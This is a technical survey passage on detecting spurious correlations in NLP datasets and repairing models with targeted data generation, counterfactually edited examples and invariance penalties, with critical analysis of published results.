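He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) point out in *Targeted Data Generation* that Ribeiro and Lundberg also found that carelessly adding data for some groups of inputs can badly damage performance on others. They also note that AdaTest extends examples supplied by a person, so someone has to find the first few from a failing group.

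### Choosing groups that more data can help

Targeted Data Generation (TDG) finds those first examples automatically. Before anyone generates more data for a group, it also estimates whether that data would help. The researchers applied TDG to SST, a sentiment dataset, and to a two-label version of MultiNLI ("entailment" and "not entailment").

TDG divides validation data into clusters of similar examples and picks the ones with the highest error rates. For each cluster *c*, it trains a new model M′ on the original training data mixed with part of the cluster, then computes two scores:

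GC(*c*) = Acc(M′, *c*_val) − Acc(M, *c*_val)

IC(*c*) = Acc(M, D_val) − Acc(M′, D_val)

Here M is the original model, *c*_val is a part of the cluster kept out of training, and D_val is the whole validation set. GC ("generalization in context") is the gain in accuracy on *c*_val after training on other examples from the cluster, and IC ("interference in context") is the resulting drop in accuracy on D_val. If accuracy rises from 60% to 66% on *c*_val and falls from 93% to 92% on D_val, GC is 6 points and IC is 1 point. A good target has a high GC and a low IC.

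When similarity was measured with general-purpose sentence vectors, errors were scattered across the clusters at random, but with the model's own internal vectors, most errors fell into a few clusters. He et al. also tried requiring every example in a cluster to have the same label. On SST, this gave an average GC of 13 points but an IC of 19 points, probably because training on a cluster of positive reviews mostly makes a model answer "positive" more often. They therefore used the model's internal vectors without the label requirement.

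Every way of clustering Quora question pairs gave high interference, so TDG rejected that dataset. Inconsistent labels probably caused the interference. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" count as duplicates in the dataset, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" do not. Adding data in a pilot brought no benefit, as expected from the interference scores.

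For the other two datasets, twelve people spent up to 90 minutes each on one cluster. GPT-3 wrote new sentences similar to those in the cluster, rather than editing particular originals. The main model and a small model trained on the cluster both classified each new sentence. Each person first saw the sentences on which the two models disagreed, since these were likely to reveal errors. The person gave the correct label, and sentences that the main model had misclassified went into the training data.

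The table shows accuracy (%) on the clusters and on a separate half of the validation data.

| Training | SST, 2 clusters | SST, overall | MultiNLI, 10 clusters | MultiNLI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 81.5 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 93.5 |
| giving weak clusters more weight | 80.4 | 93.5 | 58.6 | 93.5 |
| automatic paraphrases of the clusters | 80.0 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 86.5 |
| TDG, all clusters together | 83.0 | 94.3 | 64.9 | 93.6 |

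He and colleagues state that every cluster improved, but their results show no change for three of the ten MultiNLI clusters. Some clusters are also tiny. With a model retrained for one of these clusters, accuracy on it rose from 53.85% to 61.54%, which would match one more correct answer in a group of 13. The overall gains amount to about two more correct answers on SST and eight on MultiNLI. TDG therefore seems to have avoided harm, but the evidence that it improved the models in general is weak.

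Targeting the new data at failing clusters mattered on SST. When the researchers generated data from random examples instead, accuracy on the two clusters fell to 78.9% and overall accuracy to 93.2%. Repairs can also interfere with each other. Accuracy on one MultiNLI cluster rose from 55.6% to 66.7% when the model trained on new data for that cluster alone, but stayed at 55.6% when it trained on new data for all ten clusters.

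### Ranking word pairs by label

Clustering errors requires validation examples that the model gets wrong. Another approach is to search the training data for features that predict a label too well. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, does this for pairs of adjacent words in SNLI hypotheses. The score for a word pair *w* and a label *l* is

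LF-LMI(*w*, *l*) = log count(*w*, *l*) × log [P(*l*|*w*) / P(*l*)]

The count is how often the pair occurs with the label. The second factor is large when the label is much more common among examples with that pair than in the whole dataset. Local mutual information, the ordinary version of this statistic, multiplies by the frequency itself instead of its logarithm, so it favours very common words. The table shows both scores for "contradiction" (the figure of about 2.2 is calculated from the reported counts).

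| Word pair | Occurrences | Labelled "contradiction" | Ordinary score | With logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 3,269 | about 2.2 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 3,097 | 7.75 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1,962 | 8.26 |

The ordinary score ranks "in the" first, although that phrase gives little information about the label. The new score ranks "nobody is" first and also picks out other negations, such as "no one".

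GPT-5-mini then edits the premise of examples containing a high-scoring pair and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. Entailments become contradictions and vice versa, while half of the neutral examples become entailments and half become contradictions. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it turned an entailment into a contradiction by moving a trampoline in the premise indoors. The same hypothesis then appears with two different labels, as it did when Kaushik and colleagues' workers rewrote premises.

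Two judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, must both approve every edit, and one of them also generated the edits. Both have instructions to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent. Under that assumption, the premise "A man sits on a bench" contradicts the hypothesis "A dog is nearby", although many people would label the pair neutral.

Román Jaimes started with ELECTRA-Small, a small language model already trained on SNLI, and fine-tuned it on 14,631 originals and their edited versions. In a second experiment, each pass through this data also included 29,262 SNLI examples, with a new random sample every time. Román Jaimes calls this dynamic balanced sampling. The contrast test consists of 468 pairs from SNLI's validation data, made by the same procedure. Results were as follows (%):

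| Training | SNLI | Contrast test, accuracy | Contrast test, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| then edited pairs only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| then edited pairs and changing SNLI samples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the drop on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0 without shrinking the gain on the contrast test. It is unclear whether changing the sample matters, because it was not compared with keeping the sample fixed.

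The evidence that ELECTRA stopped using the shortcuts is weaker than these scores suggest. ELECTRA initially had an accuracy of 81.6% and a consistency of 63.5%. A model with that accuracy and independent errors would have a consistency of 67%, which is enough to explain most of the gap that Román Jaimes reads as a sign that the model was often right for the wrong reasons. No edit aims for "neutral", so only a sixth of the contrast test is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. ELECTRA could therefore have raised its score partly by answering "neutral" less often.

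Román Jaimes did not edit a random set of SNLI examples in the same way for comparison, so the benefit of choosing high-scoring word pairs is unknown. He also did not test the model on HANS or any other data from outside SNLI. The method also includes no test of whether ELECTRA relied on a particular pair such as "is sleeping".

### Shortcuts as executable tests

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for patterns that predict a label, then edits each pattern out of some examples to check whether the model's answer changes.

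For MultiNLI, the process has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not".
2. The program removes faulty and duplicate tests and runs the rest on all 5,000 examples. It keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back. This reduced 625 suggestions to ten.
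3. The program checks whether the trained model over-predicts the suspect label on examples where the pattern is present but a different label is correct.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label without seeing the original one.

These are label-preserving edits, so a model that ignores the pattern should give nearly the same answer before and after. The measure is

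Δp = p(*y*|*x′*) − p(*y*|*x*)

where *x* is the original, *x′* is the edited version and *y* is the label that the pattern predicts. If removing a negation lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −15 points. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model uses a pattern if the average drop exceeds 3 points and is statistically significant. One complete run cost under $10 in fees for the language models.

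The models tested were BERT and RoBERTa, each trained three times on MultiNLI. The table gives five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present. The values of Δp appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Δp | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
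| negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

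In total, BERT used nine patterns and RoBERTa six. The program had rediscovered the word-overlap and negation shortcuts without anyone naming them.

Both models may well use the pattern in the last row, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite that row as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. Removing the pattern changed the prediction about as much as removing negation did, but the result was not significant because only 27 edited examples were available. Both models had also over-predicted "contradiction" on real examples with the pattern.

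RoBERTa's result in the fourth row is better evidence. The model also over-predicted "contradiction" when this pattern was present, but removing the pattern from 78 examples made almost no difference, so something else in those examples probably caused the over-prediction.

An edit can leave its target pattern in place or remove other patterns too. In one example, the hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote it to state that they "cannot" take this form because the style "is unknown". The test for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit passed although the sentence still contains a negation. This could make a model's reliance on negation look smaller than it is. The same edit removed three other patterns, which could overstate the effect of each one. Label errors are less of a concern, since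 a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label.

### What UNMASK improved and what it cost

Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's edited examples only for testing, partly because edited text can bring its own quirks into the training data. For training, they ran the Python tests on the original training data to find which examples contain each shortcut, then tried several methods that use this information.

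The best method for HANS first trains a small model whose only input is which patterns are present. The main model then trains in combination with it, so it gains less from learning what the patterns already predict. The method also gives more weight to examples with uncommon combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI.

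The improvement in the overall score hides a drop in BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava report that accuracy on entailed HANS pairs stayed above 97% for all but one method, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. Half of HANS is entailed, so BERT's accuracy on those pairs must have fallen from about 99% to 93%, while its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 37%. This is still a better tradeoff than RoBERTa's with Tailor's swaps, where the loss on entailed pairs was more than half the gain on the others. By the same rough signal-detection calculation, the distance between the two kinds of pair grew from 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations. BERT therefore seems to have become somewhat better at telling them apart, as well as less biased toward answering "entailment".

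A simpler search might have done nearly as well as UNMASK. With similar training methods, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS using UNMASK's patterns and 60.5% using a list of single words that predict a label. The word list was tested in only one training run, in which BERT scored 40% on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. In the three UNMASK runs, it scored 37%, 51% and 75% on those pairs.

The benefit was clearer on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Models often treat a mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. Correcting this usually requires people to label the groups each comment mentions. UNMASK's tests recovered six of the dataset's eight groups without those labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used the tests to balance the training data and retrained only the last layer of BERT. The model's accuracy on the group of comments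 it classified worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% other researchers had achieved with human labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

With another training method, UNMASK did worse on this measure than the word list (66.0% against 69.3%). Compared with the average of three simpler searches, UNMASK made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones, so a moderator using that model would wrongly remove fewer comments but miss more abuse.

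The causal check can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether it should. In CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are often what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them is not obviously a mistake, and someone still has to decide which patterns are shortcuts.

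The check did identify a needless repair on sentiment. The patterns UNMASK found there were all ordinary sentiment words, and removing them while preserving the sentiment had no significant effect on BERT's answers. When the researchers retrained the last layer to correct for eight such patterns anyway, accuracy on IMDb barely changed and accuracy on Twitter messages fell from 79.0% to 75.3%, though they ran this experiment only once.

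### Errors that a search can miss

Román Jaimes's method can find only pairs of adjacent words, and UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a line of code. Neither can directly detect a shortcut based on tone or topic. TDG is less restricted, because its clusters can reflect anything the model represents. In one cluster, the model failed to recognise that formal and casual sentences had the same meaning, as with "He seemed too self-assured" and "He is very cocky". However, TDG does not describe its clusters, so a person has to read the examples and guess what they have in common.

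TDG also depends on errors that appear in the validation data. All 1,784 SNLI training examples with "nobody is" are contradictions. If the phrase also appears only in contradictions in the validation data, a model that always answers "contradiction" to it will make no errors on those examples for TDG to cluster. The word-pair score detects this case easily because it needs only the training labels, so the two kinds of search complement each other.

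A search for errors guided by one model may be less useful for another. BERT relied on three MultiNLI patterns that RoBERTa apparently did not, so edits aimed at them would probably do little for RoBERTa. A stronger model can also do worse on some groups. Before any repair, RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS but 3 points lower on the worst-performing group in CivilComments. Checking another model with UNMASK takes fairly little work, because the same edited examples can be reused. TDG's clusters must be rebuilt for each model, because they come from the model's internal vectors. None of these studies tested whether data collected to repair one model also repairs another.

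More recent systems apply the loop to large language models. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) describes several, including AutoDetect, which uses language-model agents to find weaknesses and then generates training data for them. The paper argues that even a precisely located weakness may not determine which remedy will work. The Quora question pairs illustrate this. TDG found groups with many errors, but those groups needed consistent labels more than new examples.

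## How edited pairs weaken a shortcut during training

Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses in an NLI training set contain "not", and that 800 of them contradict their premises. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" is right on 80% of these pairs. Adding edited copies can raise or lower that figure, depending on what the edits change.

One kind of edit flips the label but keeps the "not" in the hypothesis, for example by rewriting the premise. If every pair gets a copy edited this way, the 800 contradictions yield 800 non-contradictions, and the other 200 pairs yield 200 contradictions. "Not" then appears in the hypotheses of 2,000 pairs, half of which are contradictions.

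| Copies added | Hypotheses with "not" | Contradictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 1,000 label-flipping copies that keep "not" | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 500 such copies, spread evenly | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| 250 such copies, spread evenly | 1,250 | 850 | 68% |
| 800 copies of contradictions with "not" deleted | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 500 new contradictions made by inserting "not" | 1,500 | 1,300 | 87% |

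The same number of edits, 500, can therefore weaken or strengthen the shortcut. Deleting "not" is the easiest way to turn "The train did not leave" into something the premise entails, but it leaves the 80% unchanged. It also adds 800 non-contradictions to the hypotheses without "not", which makes "not" an even stronger predictor of contradiction.

NLI has three labels, so "contradiction" would still be the best guess at a share of 50%. Adding two edited copies of each pair, one for each of the other labels, would lower the share to a third. These counts assume that the new labels are correct.

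### Should a single word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) turn this kind of counting into a general standard. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label. "Amazing" mostly appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader checks whether the writer is negating it or being sarcastic. If there are two labels and each feature *x*ᵢ is either present or absent, the standard is p(*y*|*x*ᵢ) = ½ for every feature.

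They explain why real data falls short by imagining a writer who draws examples from a pool that meets the standard. When an example combines word *i* with the label the writer doesn't expect, the writer rejects it with probability *r*ᵢ and draws again. The expected label then makes up 1/(2 − *r*ᵢ) of the accepted examples with that word. Rejecting three quarters of the unexpected cases gives 80%, as with "not" above. More data from the same writer would make the estimate of this share more precise but wouldn't lower the share itself.

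Their test for artifacts compares the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that the standard requires:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs. In SNLI, p₀ is a third, and because Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, z must exceed about 5 to be statistically significant. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 57% of the time to reach that threshold, but 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

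The test therefore catches common words that are only slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to", which are associated with "neutral". Models seem to learn these associations. Given a single word as input, an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on SNLI gave "entailment" an average probability 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect could differ in real sentences. In the parsing data, many of the verb and preposition pairs in the 2020 contrast set were also above or close to the line, which could help explain the parser's consistency of 17.3%.

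### How often an edit should flip the label

Gardner and colleagues also work out when edited examples meet the standard. Take an edited example that contains word *i*. Let *e* be the probability that the edit inserted the word, and *s* the probability that the edit flipped the label. The proof has two steps:

1. Find *b*, the share of the expected label before the edit. If the word was already there, the share was 1/(2 − *r*). If the edit inserted it, the original came from the examples without the word, where the labels are balanced. Together, *b* = (1 − *e*)/(2 − *r*) + *e*/2.
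2. Flip a share *s* of those labels. The new share is p = *b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*s*, which rearranges to p − ½ = (*b* − ½)(1 − 2*s*).

The result is zero only if the original data was unbiased (*r* = 0), the edits inserted the word every time (*e* = 1), or the edits flipped the label half the time (*s* = ½). Nobody can add every missing word to every text, so Gardner and colleagues recommend flipping the label about half the time.

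The proof assumes that the features are independent and that whether an edit flips the label doesn't depend on which words it changes. Gardner and colleagues concede that human edits can't realistically meet these conditions and treat the result as a guideline. The formula fails for the generator that inserts "not" to make contradictions. Because the generator inserts the word every time, the formula predicts a share of 50% among its copies, but the real share is 100%.

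The formula also covers only the edited examples, but counterfactual data augmentation usually keeps the originals too. The table shows the difference this makes for a word that starts at 80% and that the edits leave in place.

| Edits that flip the label | Share among copies | Share among originals and copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 80% |
| half | 50% | 65% |
| all | 20% | 50% |

If the edited set will be used on its own, such as for testing, half of the edits should flip the label. If each original is paired with one edited copy and both are used for training, every edit should flip the label, so that the copies have the opposite bias and cancel the bias in the originals.

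In the 2020 contrast set for BoolQ, the median word had a flip rate of 43%. Many words failed the test in the original questions, but almost none did in the edited ones. For IMDb, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews looked no less biased than the originals. Gardner and colleagues take these results as an illustration of their rule. But if the IMDb edits left most words in place, the formula predicts that the edited reviews have a bias of the same size in the opposite direction, so the original and edited reviews together could be more balanced than either set alone.

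### Words that carry real information

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes between whether a word predicts the label and whether replacing the word would change the label. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

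Eisenstein then shows how hard the standard is to meet, using a small grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza is delicious" and "the sushi isn't delicious". In this grammar, "delicious" carries no information about the label only if it appears as often in negative sentences, after "isn't", as in positive ones. Ordinary text is almost never balanced like that, and a larger grammar would need many more such coincidences. He recommends focusing on words like "pizza" that predict the label even though replacing them wouldn't change it.

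"Not" is an awkward target by that criterion, because adding or removing it often changes the right answer. Eisenstein points out that neither question distinguishes negations from adjectives. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are common in language tasks. The case against the negation shortcut must instead be that it probably won't hold outside the dataset. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

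Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words isn't enough. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, so each word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. If pairs were balanced too, the same problem would arise with triples, and balancing every combination would leave the model nothing to learn.

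They add that some correlations are worth keeping, since a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts. They accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalization, but they reject the goal of removing every correlation. Their position seems right, and it supports aiming edits at a shortcut that someone has reason to distrust.

### Why a model uses the shortcut at all

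The counts explain why a shortcut pays, but not why a model would use it when the right feature is also available. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an answer based on a linear model:

- *x*₁ = *bz* + noise
- *x*₂ = *cz* + noise
- *y* = *ax*₁ + noise

In a film review, *x*₁ could stand for the words that express an opinion, *x*₂ for the words that reveal the genre, and *y* for the sentiment label. The hidden common cause *z* makes *x*₁ and *x*₂ correlate, but only *x*₁ affects the label. Ordinary linear regression on this data gives *x*₁ a weight of *a* and *x*₂ a weight of zero, so the model learns no shortcut.

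That changes if the regression sees *x*₁ only through measurement error. The genre then helps to fill in what the blurred opinion words leave out. With *a*, *b*, *c* and all the other variances set to 1, the paper's formulas give these weights:

| Variance of the error in *x*₁ | Weight on *x*₁ | Weight on *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| very large | 0.00 | 0.50 |

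A network trained on limited data represents the meaning of a review's words imperfectly, even though the words themselves are read correctly. Kaushik and colleagues argue that this has an effect similar to misreading the words.

Label-flipping edits break the link between *x*₁ and *x*₂. In the reviews that crowd workers rewrote in 2019, the film's genre stayed the same when the opinion changed, for example when a negative review of a horror film became positive, so the genre appeared equally often with both opinions. In the model, this amounts to setting *b* to zero, which makes the weight on *x*₂ zero however large the measurement error is. Kaushik and colleagues also consider the reverse direction, where the writer's sentiment causes the words. In that case, the regression uses the genre even without measurement error, and the edits also remove the link.

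*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the same cancellation to models that score answers. If an answer and its edited copy have identical irrelevant attributes, those attributes cancel out in the difference between the two, and the paper's error bound doesn't grow with their number. This result assumes that the edit changes nothing irrelevant.

### Testing the theory with random words

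If the words that editors change are like *x*₁, replacing them with random words should make a model rely more on shortcuts and do especially badly on text from other sources. Replacing the remaining words should do less harm on that text, or even help. Kaushik and colleagues tried replacing each set of words in the training data. For sentiment, the first set was the words that the 2019 workers had edited. For NLI, it was the words that annotators had marked as deciding the label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the words in one set.

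| Model and task | Words replaced | Test from the same source | Test from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| support vector machine, reviews | edited | about −11 | −28.7 (Yelp) |
| support vector machine, reviews | all others | about −10 | +1.5 (Yelp) |
| BERT, reviews | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 (Yelp) |
| BERT, reviews | all others | −16.1 | −13.6 (Yelp) |
| BERT, NLI | marked | −19.7 | −22.3 (MultiNLI) |
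| BERT, NLI | all others | −6.2 | −4.8 (MultiNLI) |

The support vector machine, a simple classifier, behaved as predicted. It lost ten points on IMDb when its training reviews kept only the edited words, but improved slightly on Yelp. BERT got worse on Yelp in both cases, but much less when its training reviews kept the edited words. The NLI result is weak evidence because the researchers used only pairs with at least ten marked words. Many of these pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so replacing the marked words destroyed more of the text than replacing the unmarked ones.

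Kaushik and colleagues did not find the predicted pattern when they used a network's attention or gradients to select the words instead of having people choose them. This calls for caution about methods such as AutoCAD, which use gradients to select where to edit.

They also compared the human edits with four automatic programs, published between 2017 and 2020, that turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. They trained four classifiers on each version of the data and tested them on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. Human edits beat the same amount of original data in all 12 comparisons. They describe the automatic edits as "often" better than original data too, but their results show this in only 8 of 48 comparisons, six of them on Twitter. These programs are old, and the theory requires only that edits reverse the opinion and leave everything else in place, whether a person or a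 program makes them.

### Penalties that depend on what causes what

Label-preserving edits, by contrast, should leave the model's answer unchanged. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely. Let *Z* be something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the genre of a film, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*.

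Checking this directly takes edited pairs. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model also leaves a statistical trace in ordinary data, so developers can train for that trace without any edits. They add one of two penalties to the training loss:

- The marginal penalty is the distance between the model's predictions on examples with *Z* = 0 and those with *Z* = 1.
- The conditional penalty measures the same distance separately within each correct label, then adds up the results.

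The choice between the marginal and conditional penalties depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. In NLI, crowd workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the label caused the text. If 80% of hypotheses with "not" and 30% of those without it are contradictions, a perfect model would answer "contradiction" at those same rates. The marginal penalty would be above zero because the rates differ. The conditional penalty would be zero, because the perfect model gives the same answer to every example with the same label.

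When a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, the text comes before the label, since readers vote after reading it. Suppose that book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. Negative reviews then tend to need better writing to get the same number of votes, because their readers are less generous. Among reviews marked helpful, a model that scores only the writing should therefore give the negative ones higher scores. The conditional penalty would wrongly discourage this difference, so the marginal penalty is correct. If the correlation instead comes from how someone selected the examples, the conditional penalty can be correct again.

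Experiments with BERT agreed with the theory. On MultiNLI, with *Z* marking whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. On one set of clothing reviews where the label came first, the marginal penalty made BERT more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

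Both penalties compare whole groups, so a model can satisfy them and still change its answer on individual examples. Edited pairs avoid that weakness. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) combines edited pairs with an explicit causal graph for images. Editing an effect should leave the predicted cause unchanged, while editing the cause should change the predicted effect to the value the causal model computes.

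### Using the direction of the edit

The methods so far treat label-flipping copies only as additional examples, and shuffling the data usually separates each copy from its original. Asai and Hajishirzi's consistency loss does use the link between related examples, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to their answers. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses the direction of the edit from original to copy.

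Represent a negative review as a vector **x**ᵢ and its positive version as **x**ⱼ. The difference **ĝ** = **x**ⱼ − **x**ᵢ is the change that should make the model's answer positive. The model's gradient **g** at **x**ᵢ is the direction in which its score for "positive" rises fastest. Gradient supervision penalises the angle between the two:

L_GS = 1 − (**g** · **ĝ**) / (‖**g**‖ ‖**ĝ**‖)

The total loss is L_main + λL_GS, where L_main is the ordinary loss and λ is a weight. For example, if the first coordinate measures opinion and the second measures how much a film resembles a romance, an edit from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) gives **ĝ** = (2, 0). A model that relies only on opinion has a gradient of (1, 0) and an L_GS of 0. A model that relies on both equally has a gradient of (1, 1) and an L_GS of 0.29, even if it classifies both reviews correctly. A model that relies only on genre has an L_GS of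 1.

Teney and colleagues trained simple models on the reviews and NLI pairs that the 2019 workers had edited. Accuracy was as follows (%):

| Training | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without edits | 82.6 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| with edits | 82.0 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| with edits and gradient supervision | 83.8 | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
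| the same, with randomly matched pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

In sentiment classification, most of the improvement on edited reviews came from the edits themselves, and gradient supervision added 0.8 to 2.5 points on each test. With random pairs, accuracy on reviews fell to roughly chance, so it matters that each original is paired with its own edited copy.

The NLI result is less impressive. Gradient supervision gained 4.4 points on MultiNLI over training with edits alone, but it also gained 3.3 points with random pairs. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from constraining the gradient at all, whichever pairs were used. The gain over training without edits was 0.8 points. The method also needs two extra backward passes per batch.

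Recent image research suggests that training on edited examples can work better than removing a shortcut from a model's internal vectors. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two methods on a simple classifier built on a large image model. On the paper's measure of improvement, training on counterfactuals scored 84.7 and 70.6 on two datasets, while deleting the direction that represents the shortcut scored 53.4 and 22.6. The paper suggests this is because a large model stores the same concept in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others. On the worst-classified group in WaterBirds, an image dataset with strong shortcuts, *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports 12% higher accuracy than with ordinary training.

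For text, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify a side effect of training on pairs in *PairCFR*. Suppose a simple model scores each example as *w*_r*x*_r + *w*_c*x*_c, where *x*_r is the edited part and *x*_c is the unchanged part. The unchanged part adds the same amount to both members of a pair, so it can't distinguish them, and training puts most of the weight on the edited part. This cancellation removes "horror" as a clue, but it also removes any useful clue that the editor left unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found a similar effect with a linear model.

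Their remedy is to add a contrastive loss, of the same form as the one that trained CORE's search system:

L_CL = −log [ e^(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / (e^(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ e^(*s*ᵢₙ/τ)) ]

Here *s* is the similarity between the model's internal vectors for two examples, *p* is an example with the same label as example *i*, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates examples. The sum covers every example in the batch with a different label, including the edited copy of *i*. Separating *i* from its copy depends on the edited words, but separating it from unrelated reviews can also use the rest of the text. The edited copy has less influence in a larger batch because the sum includes more of these other examples.

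Qiu and colleagues report that this method beat all their comparison methods, including gradient supervision, on three of four out-of-distribution datasets for both sentiment and NLI. They tested four models, none larger than the base version of T5, and describe some of the gains as slight.

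## Whether the repair extends to errors that were not edited

A team that reports an improvement from editing training examples may be making any of three claims. The narrowest is that the model makes the targeted error less often, so after training on sentences with subject and object swapped, it handles new swaps correctly. A broader claim is that the model also makes fewer related errors, for example because it no longer relies on word overlap in sentences without swaps. The broadest is that the model is more robust in general and does better on text from other sources.

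There is plenty of evidence for the narrowest claim. The other two are disputed, and much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use, because adding edited examples also makes the training set larger.

### The same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, held the amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets:

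- 8,300 NLI pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' collection, made up of 1,700 original SNLI pairs and workers' edits of them
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, sampled five times
- the 1,700 originals alone

On MultiNLI, which draws its premises from ten kinds of text, training with the edited pairs worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Results were similar on most categories of two diagnostic sets.

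Huang and colleagues plot their MultiNLI scores but don't list the numbers. Qiu and colleagues later trained on the same collection with matched amounts of data. The table shows accuracy (%) with ordinary training methods. The last two rows show results on Naik and colleagues' stress tests, which append a clause to every hypothesis without changing the correct answer.

| Test | BERT, ordinary pairs | BERT, edits | RoBERTa, ordinary pairs | RoBERTa, edits |
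|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78.9 | 73.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| MultiNLI, matched half | 57.4 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched half | 59.4 | 60.8 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| with "and true is true" | 50.8 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
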